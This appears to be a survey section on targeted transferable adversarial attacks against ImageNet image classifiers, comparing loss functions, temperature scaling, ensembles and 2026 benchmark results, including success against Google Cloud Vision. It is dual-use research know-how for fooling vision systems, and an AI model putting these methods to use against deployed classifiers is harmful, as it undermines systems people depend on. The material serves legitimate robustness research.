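Researchers usually make attacks comparable by limiting the change to each pixel, but this only partly controls the overall size of the change. According to *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026), in a benchmark of 23 transfer attacks with a limit of 16/255, many of the strongest were more visible than plain PGD. Chen, Tao and colleagues therefore recommend also matching the L2 norm when comparing attacks under such a limit.

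## Targeted attacks on ImageNet models under a fixed size limit

Most recent transfer studies on ImageNet set the same limit for every attack on how much it can change any colour value, usually 16 levels out of 255. This tests the margin more sharply than raising κ in a minimum-distance attack, because no attack can get a larger margin by using a looser limit. The most informative results come from targeted attacks, for which researchers changed the loss function but kept the networks, photographs and limit the same.

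However, *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2022) showed that more or larger steps raised the L2 norm under an unchanged limit, and that transfer rose with it. None of the studies of loss functions in this section held the L2 norm equal, so part of the gain they report could come from size. Size is unlikely to explain all of the gain, since attacks with almost the same L2 norm differed nearly threefold in Liu and colleagues' comparison.

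### One class out of a thousand

A targeted attack on ImageNet has to make the model choose one particular class out of 999 wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues computed I-FGSM attacks on ResNet-50 and tried them on DenseNet-121, another convolutional network. The untargeted attacks made DenseNet-121 misclassify images 75.4% of the time. The targeted attacks succeeded 92.4% of the time on ResNet-50, but made DenseNet-121 choose the target class 0.5% of the time.

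Far fewer changes move an image into one chosen class than out of its original class, and two networks may use different features to recognise the chosen class. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) ran targeted attacks from random noise with no limit on the size of the change, and the resulting images showed recognisable features of the target class. They infer that targeted transfer depends on features that many networks, and people, associate with the class.

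Some target classes are also much easier to reach than others. Attacks using the best loss in the study succeeded 83.8% of the time when the target was the class the model ranked second on the unaltered photograph, and 52.8% when it was the class ranked last.

### Why cross-entropy stalls

Targeted attacks usually minimize cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the source model gives the target class. The gradient of this loss with respect to the target logit is p − 1, which is −0.5 when p is 50% but only −0.001 when p is 99.9%. With two classes, p reaches 99.9% when the target logit leads by only 6.9. Zhao and colleagues instead used the negative of the target logit as the loss. Its gradient is −1 however confident the source model becomes.

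Weng and colleagues tracked the margin on ResNet-50 during attacks using cross-entropy and the logit loss. The margin kept growing under the logit loss, but under cross-entropy it rose quickly and then levelled off, and the leading logits began to fall together.

The shrinking gradient cannot be the whole explanation. These attacks use only the sign of the gradient and move each colour value by a fixed step, so halving the gradient does not shorten the step. A tiny gradient could still matter if it rounds to zero, or if older, larger gradients outweigh it in a running total. But the gradients of the two losses also differ in direction. Suppose the source model gives 90% to dog (the target), 9% to cat and 1% to fox. The logit loss does not directly lower any rival's score, whereas cross-entropy puts nine tenths of its downward pressure on cat, which is the closest rival on this network but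 not necessarily on others.

The number of steps also matters. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the logit loss was barely ahead of cross-entropy after 20 steps, at 29.3% against 26.9%. After 300 steps, the logit loss reached 72.5% and cross-entropy reached 42.6%. Earlier studies had usually stopped at 20 steps or fewer and concluded that targeted transfer was extremely difficult.

The next table gives targeted success rates for attacks computed on ResNet-50. All three studies used a standard collection of 1,000 ImageNet-like photographs, a limit of 16 grey levels and the same three techniques for improving transfer: momentum, smoothed gradients and random resizing. Zhang and colleagues ran 200 steps, and the other two studies ran 300.

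| Study | Loss | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Cross-entropy | 42.6% | 30.4% | 4.1% |
| | Negative target logit | 72.5% | 62.7% | 9.4% |
| Weng and colleagues | Cross-entropy | 42.7% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| | Negative target logit | 71.8% | 62.4% | 10.9% |
| | Cross-entropy, logits divided by 5 | 77.8% | 66.1% | 12.2% |
| | Cross-entropy, logits divided by top-two gap | 76.5% | 65.7% | 12.2% |
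| | Angle to the target class | 77.2% | 65.2% | 11.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Cross-entropy | 38.2% | 26.5% | 3.4% |
| | Relative cross-entropy | 70.2% | 59.8% | 9.3% |

The logit loss also improved attacks on a commercial service, Google Cloud Vision. Attacks computed on four networks made the service return the target class for 18 of 100 photographs with the logit loss, compared with 7 with cross-entropy.

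### Three ways to rescale the logits

Weng and colleagues kept cross-entropy for two of their methods but shrank the logits before computing the probabilities. The first divides every logit by a temperature T, as defensive distillation does. At T = 5, a lead of 35 logits counts as a lead of 7, so the loss stays active for much longer. The second divides by the current gap between the two highest logits. Once the target leads, its rescaled lead is always 1, so its probability cannot exceed 73%.

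The third loss uses the network's last layer, where each logit comes from multiplying the image's features by a list of weights for the class. Minimising this loss turns the features towards the target's weights. Only the angle between them matters, so the attack gains nothing by making all the features larger. The angle loss has a fixed minimum, while the logit loss can fall indefinitely, but attacks made on ResNet-50 transferred slightly better with the angle loss. An attack can therefore transfer well without a margin that keeps growing. However, attacks made on VGG-16 with the angle loss almost never transferred. They succeeded on DenseNet-121 0.5% of the time, compared with 13.9% for the logit loss, and Weng and colleagues could not explain why.

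The temperature T works much like κ. As T approaches zero, cross-entropy multiplied by T becomes the highest rival logit minus the target logit, or zero once the target leads, which is the Carlini–Wagner term at κ = 0. Raising T delays the point at which the gradient fades, just as raising κ delays the point at which it becomes zero. A very large T gives almost the same gradient direction as the logit loss.

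| Temperature | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 19.5% | 42.7% | 67.7% | 77.8% | 77.0% | 74.3% | 72.3% | 71.8% |

The peak at T = 5 suggests that some pressure against rival classes helps if it is spread across several of them. In the example with dog, cat and fox, dividing by 5 cuts cat's share of that pressure from 90% to about 61%.

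The best T depends on the source network, as the best κ does. From VGG-16 to DenseNet-121, T = 5 gave 7.8% and T = 50 gave 14.5%. A follow-up by the same team, *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024), therefore normalises the logits so that attackers do not have to search for the right scale for each new source. The paper reports higher success than with the logit loss.

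The relative cross-entropy loss is close to the logit loss. Zhang and colleagues take the ordinary cross-entropy and subtract its average over all classes. The softmax terms cancel, leaving the average logit minus the target logit. With 1,000 classes, the gradient is −0.999 for the target logit and +0.001 for every other logit, at any level of confidence. Zhang and colleagues also found that a network's logits nearly always add up to almost zero, so the average logit is close to zero and the two losses are nearly equal. This fits the similar results of the two losses.

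### Raising κ under the same limit

Zhao and colleagues also tested the Carlini–Wagner loss at several values of κ. Raising κ generally improved transfer up to a point, then reduced it. Removing the cap worked about as well as a well-chosen κ. Every version did worse than the logit loss. The average shortfall was 20% for attacks computed on ResNet-50, according to an earlier draft of the paper.

They suggest that the Carlini–Wagner loss holds down a rival class unnecessarily, since only the target logit needs to rise. Weng and colleagues instead attribute their own gains to widening the gap between the target logit and the others. They point out that the logit loss also raises the logits of many wrong classes, so a high target logit does not ensure a high margin. The temperature results fit a position between these two. Holding down one rival at a time works poorly, holding down none works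 well, and holding down many at once works slightly better.

### A better direction, then a larger margin

Zhang and colleagues tested both losses with and without the three aids to transfer, so the gain from changing the loss can be compared with the gain from adding the aids. These are the targeted success rates for attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Relative cross-entropy |
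|---|---|---|
| Plain I-FGSM | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| With momentum, smoothing and random resizing | 38.2% | 70.2% |

The better loss raised the success rate of a plain attack by 3.4 percentage points, and by 32 points when the attack also used random resizing, momentum and smoothing to find a direction that worked on other networks. The relative gain was larger for the plain attack, but that attack still succeeded only one time in 25, too rarely to be of much use. Random resizing accounts for most of the improvement in direction. When Zhao and colleagues tried the three aids separately, momentum and smoothing made little difference to targeted transfer.

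An attacker can also get a better direction by using several source networks. Zhao and colleagues attacked DenseNet-121 with the logit loss, using either ResNet-50 alone or four ResNets of different depths as sources. Using four sources instead of one raised the success rate from 75.9% to 99.4% under the usual limit of 16 grey levels, and from 44.5% to 92.6% under a limit of 8. Four sources at 8 grey levels did better than one at 16, so the improved direction more than made up for the smaller change. This agrees with the geometric argument about gradient alignment.

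The choice of loss may stop mattering when an attack uses enough source networks similar to the victim. In one test where the sources included close relatives of each victim, cross-entropy succeeded 87.7% of the time after 100 steps and the logit loss 88.1%. When no source was related to the victim's architecture, the logit loss again succeeded far more often.

Rescaling the logits also adds less to a stronger attack. Object-based diverse input (ODI) draws the altured image onto a random three-dimensional object, such as a pillow or a book, before computing each gradient. Weng and colleagues combined ODI with each of three losses on ResNet-50 and averaged the results over nine victim models. The logit loss gave 53.4%, a temperature of 5 gave 55.5%, and dividing the logits by the gap between the top two gave 57.2%.

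But a good loss can matter a lot in a different kind of attack. The same team trained a separate network to generate the alterations, using ResNet-50 as the source model. Raising T from 1 to 5 increased this attack's average success rate on four other networks from 76% to 90%.

### The 2026 benchmark

The review by Wang and colleagues benchmarks targeted attacks with a limit of 16/255 and 300 steps. Its published averages include five defences and ResNet-50, the source model for most of the attacks. The averages below exclude these and cover three convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four vision transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin).

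| Method | How it works | Convolutional | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | Chooses a combination of image transformations at each step | 83% | 74% |
| M3D | Trains a generator against two classifiers | 76% | 51% |
| SASD-WS | Retrains the source and approximates an ensemble | 76% | 38% |
| Everywhere | Attacks many regions of the image together | 60% | 49% |
| CFM | Mixes the image's internal features with those of clean images | 55% | 42% |
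| Logit loss | Raises the target logit | 20% | 11% |
| Logit Margin | Rescales the logits | 20% | 10% |

The top method, L2T, was designed for untargeted attacks. Among methods that change the objective, feature mixing (CFM) is far ahead of both logit losses. Only the CFM results support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that altering a network's internal features consistently beats altering its logits. FFT, which fine-tunes an attack in feature space, averaged 13.3% overall, below the logit loss at 14.8%.

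The benchmark probably understates how well the logit loss works. There, it fooled ResNet-50 itself only 57.2% of the time, while the nearly equivalent relative cross-entropy loss reached 98.9% in Zhang and colleagues' test. The logit loss fooled VGG-16 22.8% of the time, compared with 62.7% in the original study. Different network weights could explain part of the gap, since Wang and colleagues recommend newer ResNet weights that are harder to fool. They also exclude combinations of methods from different categories, and a better loss gains most from such combinations. The benchmark has no plain cross-entropy attack under the same settings, so it cannot show how many percentage points the loss adds.

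Differences in computing time also affect the ranking. Many newer methods compute gradients on several altered copies of the image at every step. *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared five transformation methods in untargeted attacks, using the same number of copies for each. Random resizing, the oldest of the five, did best, and all five improved with more copies.

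Every method in the table did worse on transformers, but the results varied more between transformers than the averages suggest. L2T succeeded 93.6% of the time on Visformer, which combines convolutional and transformer layers, and 41.5% on ViT, a purer transformer. For the logit loss, the figures were 24.7% and 2.4%. An attacker who has only a convolutional source model will therefore probably gain little from a large margin against ViT unless the attack direction also improves.

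### When extra confidence stays with the source

Zhang and colleagues found that untargeted attacks can push the true class much further down the source network's ranking of 1,000 classes without fooling the victim network much more often. For plain I-FGSM, switching from cross-entropy to the relative loss moved the true class's average rank from 753rd to 1,000th on the source, ResNet-50, and from 34th to 72nd on the victim, DenseNet-121. The share of images that DenseNet-121 misclassified rose only from 75.4% to 75.8%. The Carlini–Wagner loss left the true class much higher, at about 15th on DenseNet-121, yet fooled it 76.5% of the time. The relative loss did push the true class further down on DenseNet-121, but apparently on images that the network already misclassified.

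An unlimited reward for confidence can also weaken the effect of a term that improves the alteration's direction. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) optimises the alteration to work on both the whole image and a random crop, and rewards similar internal features in the two. The similarity score has a maximum, but the target logit can keep rising, so when the paper combined the two rewards, the search favoured the logit and the similarity term brought only a small gain. A cap on the logit reward, such as κ, might give the similarity term more influence, though the paper did not test one.

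### Defended source models

The limits of the margin are clearest on adversarially trained victims. In Weng and colleagues' ODI experiments, two such victims predicted the target class at most 1.7% of the time, regardless of the attack's source model and loss. In the 2026 benchmark, L2T reached only 0.2% on an adversarially trained network. OPS, which applies random transformations and perturbations during the search, reached 45.2%, but it did much worse than L2T on ordinary victims.

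Changing the source model can help where a larger margin does not. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* reports average error rates for nine untargeted attacks on 85 ImageNet victim models. The perturbation limit was only 4 grey levels, and the defended source model in this table had middling robustness among the available models.

| Source | Error of undefended victims | Error of defended victims |
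|---|---|---|
| No attack | 24.2% | 28.3% |
| Undefended | 57.4% | 30.0% |
| Defended | 32.4% | 32.6% |

The defended source added 4.2 percentage points of error against defended victims, compared with 1.7 for undefended sources. Against undefended victims, it added 8.2 points, while undefended sources added 33.2. An attacker therefore does best with a source of the same kind as the victim. Choosing the most robust source brought no further advantage. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, a defended source's robustness did not reliably predict how well its attacks transferred to other defended networks.

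The LGV attack was an exception to the matching rule. It trains the source further at a high learning rate before attacking it, and with the same defended source it raised the error of undefended victims to 55.0%. The study suggests that the extra training removes some of the source's robustness. This would make the defended source more like an undefended one, which would explain why LGV's attacks work on undefended victims.
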